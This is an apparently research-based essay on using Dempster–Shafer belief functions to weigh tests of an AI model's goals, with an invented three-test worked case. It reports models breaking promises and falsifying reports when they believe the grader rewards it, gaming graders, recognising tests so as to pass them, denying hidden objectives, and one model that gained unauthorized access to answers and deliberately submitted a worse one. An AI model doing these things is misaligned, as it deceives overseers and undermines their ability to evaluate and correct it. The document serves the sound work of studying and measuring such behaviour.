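Many AI models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a model may come to pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals produce the same actions. A model that tells the truth in an honesty test might value honesty, or it might expect truthful answers to score well. The result therefore supports the set of both goals without favouring either, just as a low pressure reading could indicate a bad motor or a bad seal.

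Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that can separate these goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developers want the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is seeking reward.

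Changing one belief at a time doesn't work. Preliminary experiments used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from documents that European law favoured a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too. Telling the model that the grader and users have opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

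The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Difference |
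|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. The result also held in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to regulators.

For a broader measurement, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Write R₁ for the share of programs that show a style when the grader supposedly prefers it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ for the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

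gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from levelling off when a style is very common or very rare. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little when both parties were drawn from users, leadership and European law. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

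To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but a critic could equally count the result as an error of the test. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

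This is good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader during that run, but weaker evidence about the model's goals as a whole. The method compares only the parties the researchers chose, so it could miss something with a stronger influence than the grader. It also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, so mass for "reward-seeking" has to cover both. A gap of zero is hard to interpret too, because the invented documents sometimes fail to affect what a model does.

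An analyst also can't use the percentages directly as masses. The model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but this doesn't justify entering 0.87 as support for reward-seeking, because the figure doesn't measure how likely such a result would be under each possible goal. Estimating that likelihood would require many models with known goals, and this study had only a handful.

### Tests that fail together

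Even with a workable frame, an analyst needs distinct evidence to use Dempster's rule, and goal tests have a lot in common.

Different goal tests may share a judge. Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score how harmful the responses of GPT-4.1 models were. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies of emergent misalignment still use the first study's scoring convention, although the measured rate of misalignment changes with the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. If a judge misclassifies dark humour as malice, the same error will affect every test that uses that judge. Domingues and colleagues therefore average the results of two judges from different model families, which reduces the problem but can't remove errors that both judges make.

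Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, the three measures that Vaugrante and colleagues used had correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. This agreement isn't itself a sign of shared error, because measures that work should all give higher scores to more harmful models. Dempster's rule requires that, among equally harmful models, a misleading score on one measure doesn't make a misleading score on another more likely. To check this, researchers would have to know how harmful each model really is.

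Awareness of being tested is probably the most serious shared cause of error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model recognised tests so often that the results were unreliable. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass many tests for the same reason.

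In an invented example, an aligned model passes every test, while a misaligned model recognises 40 per cent of tests and passes all of those, but passes only 20 per cent of the rest. The misaligned model's chance of passing any one test is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If each likelihood is divided by the largest, a pass assigns a mass of 0.48 to "aligned" and 0.52 to the whole frame. After n passes, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.52ⁿ that the model is aligned.

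That is correct if the model recognises each test independently. But suppose all the tests share a style of prompt, so that the model recognises either all of them or none. A misaligned model then passes all n tests with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2ⁿ, which never falls below 0.4.

| Tests passed | Belief in "aligned" from Dempster's rule | Correct belief if awareness is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
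| 2 | 0.730 | 0.576 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.600 |

When awareness is shared across tests, those after the second add almost no evidence, yet Dempster's rule still raises the belief to near certainty. The results never conflict, so the analyst gets no warning. Denœux's cautious rule would keep the belief at 0.48 however many tests the model passed, which is a little too low but a much smaller error.

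A better remedy is to add the shared uncertainty to the frame, as Shafer did for the burglar and the dog. The analyst would ask both what the model's goal is and whether it recognised the tests, and would treat evidence about recognition as a separate item. That evidence is hard to get, because a model's written reasoning may not mention a test that it has recognised. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

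More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test whenever it is given such work.

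### Unknown error rates

An analyst who doubts a test can discount its evidence, but to do so they need the test's failure rate. Estimating that rate requires models whose goals are known, and these are scarce because nobody can read off an ordinary model's goals. Researchers therefore plant goals in models themselves. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in the scoring system used to train it and hides this. In an earlier exercise, four teams of people tried to discover the hidden objective of a previous version.

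If researchers had many such models, they could measure how often a test detects a planted goal and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a test flags 8 of 10 models with the goal and 1 of 10 without it. Dividing both likelihoods by the larger one gives the goal a mass of 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875 when the test flags a new model. This estimate is uncertain with so few models. A true false-alarm rate of 0.3 would produce at most one false alarm in ten about 15 per cent of the time, and would reduce the mass to 0.625. The rates also may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues warn that the brief training behind their planted goals probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

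If awareness of being tested only ever makes a model behave better, testers should discount passes and can take any failure at face value, like a failed round of the Miller–Rabin test. But the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes the opposite error, in which a model misbehaves to give researchers what they seem to want. Where that happens, testers should discount failures too.

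A model may also adjust its results deliberately. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Discounting can't represent this deception. The analyst would have to model what the deceiver is trying to achieve, which is what the test was meant to determine.

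### Belief functions in safety arguments

No published study appears to apply belief functions to tests of an AI system's goals. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) lists recent uses of the theory with language models, such as detecting invented content, resolving conflicts between retrieved documents and combining the verdicts of AI judges. Huang and colleagues' misbehaviour detector comes closer, but it assesses a model's outputs rather than its goals.

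*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) scores reports from teams of AI agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The score gives more weight to claims based on direct observation than to inferred ones, and it penalizes contradictions. Kamelhar calls this a simplification of Dempster–Shafer theory. He considered Dempster's full rule but rejected it because the results that agents collect within one investigation are not independent, and because the calculation would be too large. The first reason applies equally to a batch of goal tests that share a judge and a prompt style.

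Engineers have more experience with belief functions in safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough to use by breaking that claim into smaller claims and supporting those with evidence. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in such arguments. They looked for cases in which each method gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine methods, including five of the six that used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative. For the sixth, they had no worked example to start from.

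Only two of the twelve methods came with empirical evidence, and that evidence was limited. One team compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students. After a presentation, the other team asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 said it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that all such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They also noted that the developers of one Dempster–Shafer method admitted that safety arguments often violate its assumption of independent evidence.

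*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a type of counterexample that is especially relevant to goal tests. A claim rests on 20 smaller claims, 19 with strong support and one with very little. Many methods still give the main claim high confidence, because the majority outweighs the exception. They would do the same for a model that passes 19 goal tests and fails one badly, although the failed test might be the only one the model didn't recognise as a test.

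Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, avoids this by requiring assessors to check the logic of the argument and resolve every serious objection before they calculate confidence, which they do with ordinary probabilities. A badly failed test would therefore stop the process until someone had explained it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Dempster–Shafer theory plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim, but think it represents the logical steps of an argument poorly and adds nothing to their approach. They also take the large number of rival combination rules as a sign that the theory's users have not settled how to apply it.

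Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to advanced AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They mention Dempster–Shafer theory as an option but chose Assurance 2.0, partly because of Graydon and Holloway's criticism. Their example is an argument that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, so it concerns the model's abilities, not its goals. Even a small fragment of the argument, with seven components, needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to reach 95 per cent overall. Multiplying the seven confidences gives about 0.952, and adding the seven doubts of 0.007 gives a total doubt of 0.049.

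By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either of these calculations for general use, because both give very low confidence almost regardless of the argument's structure. In their newer method, confidence can rise when different kinds of evidence rule out different concerns. This makes the target easier to reach, but adding more tests that share a weakness does not raise confidence. No current goal test comes near 99.3 per cent reliability.

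### Why an analyst might use them anyway

The best argument for belief functions here is that they can record exactly how little a goal test establishes. If both an honest model and a reward-seeking model would pass an honesty test, a pass supports the set of those two goals. When the analyst records it that way, it doesn't conflict with a later test that points to reward-seeking. Much apparent disagreement between goal tests may come from reading too much into each result, as with Haiku's votes on water policy. Requiring analysts to report a single score or the one most likely goal encourages this mistake.

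Bloomfield and Rushby's way of weighing evidence leads to a similar discipline. One measure that they recommend for a result E and a claim C is

log[ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If the only alternative to intended behaviour is reward-seeking, and both kinds of model pass the honesty test 95 per cent of the time, the log of the likelihood ratio is log 1 = 0, so a pass is no evidence for intended behaviour. Pearl would point out that someone who reports these likelihoods doesn't need masses. Masses are more useful when a test can separate some groups of goals but nobody can say how the support divides within a group.

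A mass function is also attractive because it needs no agreed prior, and experts disagree widely about how likely reward-seeking or deception is before any test. But people deciding whether to release a model could easily mistake the degree of belief assigned to "safe" for the probability that the model is safe.

Assigning masses may be more useful than the combined result. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case by exposing its weak points. To assign masses, an analyst must write down which goals are on the list, which of them each result could distinguish, and whether the system's awareness of being tested could explain several passes. Building a Bayesian network, which maps how uncertain quantities depend on one another, would require the same answers. It handles shared causes more naturally,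 but needs many more probabilities that nobody has measured.

For now, belief functions are safer for comparing assumptions than for certifying a model. The analyst can calculate the result once treating the tests as distinct and once assuming a shared cause of error, and can vary the discounts over a plausible range. If the conclusion changes, as it did in the example of the 20 passed tests, the next experiment should test which assumption is true.

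## A worked case of three goal tests that disagree

A developer wants to know what goal a newly trained coding model has, and three tests seem to give different answers. The case is invented, including its results and masses. This section uses real experiments only to check whether the masses are plausible.

The frame has three answers:

- I: the goal that the developers intended
- G: pleasing the grader, the program that scored the model's work in training
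- H: some other goal

A model can have several goals at once, so the analyst asks which one prevails when they conflict in coding tasks. This makes the answers mutually exclusive. H covers all other goals, which makes the list complete but groups goals that may have little in common.

In the first test, the model behaves well on graded tasks. In the second, researchers train copies of the model to believe that the grader and the users want different things, and the copies do what the grader wants. In the third, they ask the model about its goals, and it answers that it is trying to do what its developers intended.

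### The careless version

Suppose an analyst takes the first two tests at face value. The model behaved well on 90 per cent of the graded tasks, so the analyst assigns a mass of 0.9 to I. The copies sided with the grader in 90 per cent of trials in the second test, so the analyst assigns 0.9 to G. Both times, the analyst assigns the remaining 0.1 to H to account for the exceptions.

This case has the same structure as Zadeh's example of the two doctors. The tests overlap only on H, the hypothesis that the model has some other goal, and each gives it 0.1. Their product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the conflict K is 0.99. Dempster's rule rescales the 0.01 to 1, so the developer would conclude that the model certainly has a goal that neither test favored. Yager's rule leaves H at 0.01 and assigns the remaining 0.99 to the whole frame, so the developer would learn almost nothing.

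The analyst has made two mistakes. The first is treating the exceptions as evidence for H, when an occasional bad answer could simply be an error. Moving each 0.1 to the whole frame gives I and G 0.474 each and leaves 0.053 uncommitted. K is still 0.81 because of the second mistake, which is assigning the first test's 0.9 to I alone. A model whose goal is to please its grader will also behave well on graded tasks, so that 0.9 belongs on {I, G}. With both corrections, K falls to 0 and the belief in G is 0.9.

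That is still too high, because the 90 per cent figures are rates of behaviour, not degrees of support.

### What each test can distinguish

To set better masses, the analyst asks how often a model with each goal would produce the result.

| Result | Mass | What the mass assumes |
|---|---|---|
| good behaviour on graded tasks | 0.8 on {I, G} | a model with goal H would behave this well a fifth as often as the others |
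| siding with the grader against users | 0.7 on G | a model with goal I or H would do this 0.3 times as often as one with goal G |
| the model's own account | 0.3 on I | a model with goal G or H would give this account 0.7 times as often as one with goal I |

The rest of each test's mass goes on the whole frame.

The first two results no longer conflict, because G belongs to both sets. Combining them gives a mass of 0.7 on G, 0.24 on {I, G} and 0.06 on the whole frame. The next table shows the result of combining these masses with the model's own account.

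| First two tests | Own account: I, 0.3 | Own account: whole frame, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| G, 0.70 | 0.210, no overlap | 0.490, G |
| I or G, 0.24 | 0.072, I | 0.168, I or G |
| whole frame, 0.06 | 0.018, I | 0.042, whole frame |

K is therefore 0.21, and dividing the other products by 0.79 gives:

| Goal | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| I, intended | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| G, pleasing the grader | 0.62 | 0.89 |
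| H, some other goal | 0 | 0.05 |

G is now the best-supported goal, I remains possible, and H is nearly ruled out. Graydon and Holloway complain that such methods usually rest on one illustrative example with a plausible result, and this invented case has the same weakness, even though its result looks sensible.

### How firm the masses are

The 0.7 for siding with the grader is the easiest mass to compare with a real experiment. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on models with known goals. The model trained to please the grader favoured the grader on all four sets of coding tasks, but the model trained to please users also leaned towards the grader on three of them.

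If the analyst takes these counts literally and uses the user-pleasing model to represent both I and H, the likelihoods are 1 for G and 0.75 for the others, so the mass on G is only 0.25. Belief in G then falls to 0.19 and belief in I rises to 0.24, which reverses their order.

This is probably too harsh. The user-pleasing model's leanings were slight, so a test that counted only large shifts would have made fewer mistakes. One model on four sets of tasks is also a poor basis for an error rate. But the experiment doesn't establish 0.7 either, and an analyst might reasonably choose 0.5, which would make the belief in G 0.41.

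There are two other reasons for caution about this mass. The test measures copies of the model after further training, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check that training for side effects. The result will also favour the grader if the documents about the grader are more believable than those about users. That bias can't explain a change between two versions of a model given the same documents, so a rise during training is better evidence than a single measurement.

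If the researchers had stated the two preferences in the prompt, the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. If the model sided with the users after such a prompt, the result would therefore support {I, G}, not I alone.

The model's own account of its goals is even harder to weigh. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 hidden objectives in its prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, and told it to keep them secret. When asked, the model always denied having a hidden objective. A denial that the model would give whether or not it had a hidden objective should have a mass of 0.

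Li and colleagues then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which it said truthfully whether its previous answer had been correct. Afterwards it admitted its hidden objectives almost every time, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0 to 0.98. False alarms occurred in at most 1 per cent of cases, so an F1 score of 0.98 implies that the model still hid the objective about 4 per cent of the time. A denial from such a model would put a mass of about 0.96 on I.

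In the invented case, giving the model's own account a mass of 0 would raise the belief in G to 0.70. A mass of 0.96 would lower it to 0.09 and raise the belief in I to 0.88. The 0.96 isn't justified here because the objectives in the experiment were written in the prompt, and even an honest model may be unable to describe a goal it acquired in training. The 0.3 is a guess between "worthless" and "validated on a different problem", and it would need to be validated itself before anyone relied on it.

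### What "some other goal" includes

The 0.8 on {I, G} has no effect on the belief in G, which is still 0.62 when that mass is set to 0. The first test affects only the plausibility of H, which rises from 0.05 to 0.27 without that test.

But the assumption behind the 0.8 is doubtful. Redwood Research argues that a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to gain influence for a goal of its own, would score about as well as a model that wants high scores. A model with a patchwork of narrower motives might too. If H includes such models, good behaviour on graded tasks doesn't count against H, and all of the first test's mass should go to the frame.

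The second test can't separate a schemer from a model with goal G either, so its 0.7 then belongs on {G, H}. Combining this with the model's own account gives quite a different result:

| Goal | H excludes schemers | H includes schemers |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.11 to 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.38 |
| G | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0 to 0.89 |
| H | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.89 |
| G or H | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.89 |

Each entry is an interval from belief to plausibility. The evidence against the intended goal is as strong as before, but it no longer distinguishes G from H. The earlier support for G alone came from assuming that a model with some other goal would behave worse in the first test or side with the grader less often in the second.

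The developer should therefore split H into schemers and other goals, or report the support for "G or H" and leave it undivided.

### Other rules

With the original careful masses, the analyst can compare Dempster's rule with three alternatives:

| Rule | I | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.11 to 0.38 | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Yager | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.04 |
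| PCR5 | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.04 |

All four rules rank G first. They differ most on H, which is five times as plausible under Yager's rule as under Dempster's. The conflict is between a test that points to G and an account that points to I, and neither supports H. Yager's rule still moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame, which includes H, while Dubois and Prade's hybrid keeps it on {I, G}. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid to Yager's rule here.

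The figures for Yager's rule come from combining all three results at once. If the analyst combines the second and third results before adding the graded tasks, the plausibility of H falls to 0.08.

### Adding a prior

Pearl showed that a reader with a prior can use the plausibilities as likelihoods. In the last column, the prior is 0.9 for I and 0.05 each for G and H.

| Goal | Graded tasks | Grader against users | Own account | Product | Uniform prior | Prior of 0.9 on I |
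|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Given the same evidence, one reader finds G twice as likely as I and another finds I eight times as likely as G, because their priors differ. If G and H share the rest of the prior equally, I ends up more likely than G whenever the prior for I is above 0.54. For a reader whose prior for I is 0.9, the probability of G is 0.11, far below the belief in G of 0.62.

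For the reader who starts with I at 0.9, the tests more than double the probability of G and nearly eliminate H. These changes almost cancel out, so I only falls to 0.88. If H includes schemers, the likelihoods become 0.3 for I and 0.7 for both G and H, so G and H both rise and I falls to 0.79. The probability that the model has an unintended goal then doubles, from 0.10 to 0.21.

A prior of 0.9 needs justification, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to choose a lower one when the scoring is flawed. If some of the test cases used to score a coding model are wrong, a model that only writes correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the wrong test cases, so training favours the second model. This is evidence against the intended goal, but it doesn't rule it out.

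A developer might instead base the 0.9 on the model's good behaviour so far. In that case the analyst must leave out the first test, or the same behaviour will count twice.

### A shared cause of error

A model that recognises tests might, for that reason, both behave well on the graded tasks and give a reassuring account of itself. Denœux's cautious rule does not correct for this shared cause, because these tests support three different sets, and in that case the rule gives the same result as Dempster's rule.

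If G is true, only the model's own account was misleading, and if I is true, only the second test was. Correlation between the tests' errors changes neither product, provided that the 1s in the likelihood table are real probabilities. But if H is true, all three results were misleading, and the product of 0.042 assumes that the three errors were independent. If the errors overlap as much as their separate rates allow, the likelihood of H rises to 0.2, the smallest of the three error rates. With a uniform prior, the probability of H is then 0.17 instead of 0.04, and that of G falls to 0.58.

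So an analyst who ignores dependence will be too confident that the model has no hidden goal of another kind, which is the possibility a developer most needs to take seriously.

### Which choices moved the answer most

The next table varies one choice at a time and uses Dempster's rule except in the first row.

| Choice | Alternatives | Belief in G |
|---|---|---|
| combination rule | the four rules above | 0.49 to 0.64 |
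| mass from graded tasks | 0 or 0.8 | 0.62 either way |
| mass from grader against users | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.19, 0.41 or 0.62 |
| mass from the model's own account | 0, 0.3 or 0.96 | 0.70, 0.62 or 0.09 |
| whether H includes schemers | no or yes | 0.62 or 0 |

In the careless version, the choice of combination rule determined whether the result was certainty about H or near-total ignorance. Once the masses reflect what each test can distinguish, the rule matters less than almost anything else. Deciding which goals could explain each result had the largest effect, since it raised the belief in G from 0 to 0.62 and could return it to 0. The prior has nearly as large an effect, moving the probability of G between 0.11 and 0.67.

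An analyst with a spare day should therefore spend most of it on the second column of the likelihood table and the definition of H, and very little on choosing a rule.

### Choosing the next test

Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can use numbers to see which doubts matter most. The largest doubt here is whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. More graded tasks would not help, since both kinds of model do well on them. Repeating the second test with new coding tasks could strengthen the case against I, but it would not distinguish G from H.

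Redwood Research describes an experiment, called an honest test, that might distinguish a model that cares only about its current reward from one that wants lasting influence. The developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The first kind of model should accept, even if the developers then decide not to release it, while the second should decline to avoid revealing its goal.

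Suppose a model with goal G accepts 60 per cent of the time, and a model with goal I or H accepts 5 per cent of the time. These rates are invented too. Start from the version in which H includes schemers, where G and H each have a belief of 0:

| Result of the honest test | Mass from the test | Belief in I | Belief in G | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | 0.92 on G | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0 |
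| declines | 0.58 on {I, H} | 0.11 | 0 | 0.36 |

The test is worth running because either result would be informative. Accepting the offer is stronger evidence than declining it, because a model that wants reward may decline if it doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty, and warns that training a model against such tests may only teach it to distrust them.

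If the model declines, the analyst still has to separate I from H. Evidence from the model's internal activity might help, and it may share fewer weaknesses with the behavioural tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Such experiments don't depend on the model's self-reports, but an analyst would need their error rates before converting the results into masses.

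### A reporting checklist

A reader who sees only "belief in G: 0.62" can't reconstruct any of this. As Pearl points out, the gap between belief and plausibility doesn't show how far the sources disagreed either. In the careless version, that gap was 0 for every goal, although K was 0.99. A report on goal tests should therefore include at least the items below, which are filled in for this case.

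| Item | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Frame | I, G and H, for coding tasks only, with separate results for H with and without schemers |
| Source of each mass | all invented; a real report would give the error rates behind each mass and the number of models with known goals used to measure them |
| Dependence | recognising a test could affect both the graded tasks and the model's own account; with a uniform prior, linked errors could raise H from 0.04 to 0.17 |
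| K before normalization | 0.21, entirely between the grader-against-users test and the model's own account |
| Other rules | belief in G from 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Other priors | G at 0.67 with a uniform prior and 0.11 with a prior of 0.9 on I; I overtakes G at a prior of 0.54 |
| Next test | an honest test, with the masses for accepting and declining fixed before anyone runs it |
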